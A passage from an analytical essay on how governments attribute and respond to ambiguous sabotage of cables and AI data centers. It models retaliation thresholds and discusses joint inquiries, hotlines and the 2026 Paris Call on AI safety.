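| Fitburg, 2025 | Two data cables | Boarding, prison sentences now under challenge |
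| Svalbard, 2026 | Nothing | Confrontation at sea, private and public warnings |

None of these cases led to open military retaliation. This is evidence against the idea that any ambiguous damage will lead to escalation, but it is weak evidence about crisis stability in an AI race, because none of the losses was large enough to tempt a government to take a serious risk. Russia had already stopped deliveries through Nord Stream 1, and Nord Stream 2 had never entered service. Data traffic took other routes when cables broke. Both supporters and critics of MAIM could have predicted restraint over losses like these.

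By contrast, the United States struck Iranian oil platforms in 1988, days after a mine damaged one of its warships. That loss was more provocative than a broken cable, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. If the United States lost a cluster it considered vital and suspected China, it would face both a loss provocative enough to lead to retaliation, as in 1988, and a nuclear-armed suspect of the kind that has encouraged caution in Europe. None of the cases above has that combination.

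Public records also omit secret retaliation. A government that responded to a broken cable with a cyberattack would have good reasons not to disclose it, and the target of the cyberattack might too.

Governments confident enough to punish Russia have sometimes chosen milder measures. After an attempted drone attack on Leipzig/Halle Airport in August 2026, Germany closed a Russian consulate in Bonn and a cultural center in Berlin, steps it could reverse if its suspicion turned out to be wrong. That same month, the director of the CIA traveled to Moscow, partly to warn against escalating sabotage in Europe.

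### How fear lowers the standard of proof

A simple model shows why a larger loss could change this behavior. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected state is guilty, *W* the cost of punishing the wrong party, and *N* the cost of letting a guilty one go. Retaliation has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, because it does harm if the suspect is innocent. Holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *N*. Retaliation is the cheaper choice if

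*p* > *W*/(*W* + *N*)

| Cost of letting a guilty state go | Retaliate if the probability of guilt exceeds |
|---|---|
| One third of the cost of punishing the wrong one | 75% |
| The same | 50% |
| Four times as much | 20% |
| Ten times as much | 9% |

Suppose a fire destroys a large American data center, and intelligence analysts put the chance that China ordered it at 30%. When tensions are low, American leaders might consider a mistaken attack on China three times as bad as letting a guilty China go unpunished. They would then wait for more evidence, because retaliation would make sense to them only if the chance of China's guilt were above 75%. Now suppose they believe that the loss could decide a race to superintelligence, and that an unpunished China would destroy the next data center too. If they consider letting a guilty China go four times as bad as a mistaken attack, the threshold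 falls to 20%. The same evidence would then give them reason to retaliate, despite a 70% chance that China did not order the fire. Even the hypothetical cable evidence discussed earlier, which left about a 20% chance that a given state was behind a break, would just meet this threshold.

Fear can also make a government more inclined to believe that a rival is guilty. Analysts who know that the rival is desperate to catch up will start with a higher probability of sabotage before they examine the damage. In a close race, the threshold for responding could therefore fall while the estimated probability of guilt rose. An innocent rival would have reason to worry about any fire or power failure on the other side and might put its forces on alert, which would look like further evidence of guilt.

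### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out the harm a guilty state can do by hitting back. If *E* is that harm, the threshold becomes *W*/(*W* + *N* − *E*), and retaliation is never worthwhile if *E* is at least as large as *N*. In the quiet year, *N* is only a third of *W*, so if China's response did even that much harm, retaliation would be a mistake however certain China's guilt was. In the race, *N* is four times *W*. If a guilty China's response did as much harm as a mistaken attack, the threshold would rise only from 20% to 25%. Fear of escalation is therefore a much stronger restraint when little is at stake, as in the Baltic, than when leaders believe that everything is at stake.

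The model also includes only two choices, but a government can choose a response with a lower *W*, such as closing a consulate, or wait. British police stopped treating the Heathrow fire as a possible crime after five days. Waiting that long is worthwhile unless leaders expect another attack in the meantime, and fear makes them more likely to expect one. A low threshold also gives absurd results when there are several suspects, because China and Russia could both exceed 20% for the same fire.

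In an AI race, *W* may be lower than it should be. Leaders who want to stay ahead might see damage to an innocent rival's cluster as partly a benefit, and the outage would give them an excuse. Demanding near-certainty before responding protects innocent rivals, but if saboteurs know that a government does this, they have an incentive to leave just too little evidence to meet its standard.

Nobody can measure *W* and *N*, so leaders' beliefs about them matter more than their true values. The engineering evidence suggests that leaders should usually put *N* fairly low, since losing one site would delay a large country, or a training run that can continue without that site, by days rather than months. Backup capacity helps keep the peace because it reduces the harm a country risks by leaving a suspicious outage unpunished. This is much of the appeal of the resilience that Mazarr recommends.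 Backups would help less if the country's leading project depended on one campus.

### Investigating together

Sweden's refusal to join its neighbors' Nord Stream inquiry suggests that the United States and China would not run a joint criminal investigation. They could more easily agree to an inquiry limited to the physical cause, which would need burned equipment and power records rather than intercepted messages. If it found an accidental fault, it would clear every suspect. A panel of engineers from countries outside the dispute could do the work, as engineers from unaffected grid operators did after the Iberian blackout. American companies would still worry about letting foreigners inspect an AI data center, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on which parts and records the panel could examine.

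Setting up an inquiry after the damage is much harder, because any proposal looks like a political maneuver. When Russia asked for a UN-led inquiry into the Nord Stream damage in February 2023, it said it doubted the integrity of the Danish, German and Swedish investigations (UN News, *UN Security Council debates Nord Stream pipeline incidents*, 2023). The Security Council rejected the proposal in March, with three votes in favor, none against and 12 abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Draft Resolution Establishing Commission to Investigate Sabotage*). If the Council considered an inquiry into damage to an American data center, either the United States or China could also veto it.

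China co-sponsored the Russian proposal and voted for it. Its foreign ministry argued that an international investigation "can forge synergy with existing national inquiries" (Security Council Report, 2023). China was not a suspect in that case, so its vote is weak evidence that it would accept such an inquiry into its own conduct. An American negotiator could still quote China's argument back to it.

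### Hotlines and repair access

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement for AI computing would require each government to tell the other about a major unexplained outage before acting on it. These exchanges would be most useful for letting each government explain its own behavior. Washington could say that it had moved forces as a precaution, and Beijing could point out that its ships were nowhere near a broken cable.

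A denial alone would be weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would issue one too. The suspect would also have to offer something a guilty state would be reluctant to give, such as access to a ship and its crew. A hotline works only if the other side answers, and China's defense minister declined a call from the Pentagon in February 2023 after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The British and Norwegian visit to Moscow shows that hostile governments can talk privately about sabotage, but in that case one side already knew what it wanted to say.

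States could agree in advance to let repair ships in quickly, even during a crisis. This would avoid months of negotiation like those in the Red Sea in 2024. It would also shorten outages, so leaving the damage unpunished would do less harm. States could also let an observer examine the broken cable ends when the crew lifts them. For AI, the benefit would mostly go to overseas users who rely on the cables, since a burned data center needs new chips and transformers more than a foreign repair crew.

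### The Paris Call

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France, Finland, Norway and Japan, as signatories of a declaration dated November 9, 2026. Earlier counts were lower because the list remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The declaration, also known as the Paris Call, commits signatories to information sharing and early warning systems. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

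Its alerts are meant for "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and for other early signs of serious harm. The text does not mention physical damage to data centers, power supplies or cables, though a broad reading of "serious harm" could include it. The signatories could easily make that explicit when they agree on how to classify incidents, but so far they have promised only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

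The signatories of the Paris Call include several countries that already patrol or investigate cables in northern Europe, so shared alerts could help them compare unexplained failures. The Call covers AI computing less well. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Microsoft is on the Dutch government's list of signatories, though OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The United States and China did not sign. Incident sharing also came up at the 2026 G7 summit, according to Brookings, but China is not a G7 member. An American company that signed the Call could warn the US government about a suspicious failure within minutes, but the US government would still have no agreed way to ask the Chinese government about it.
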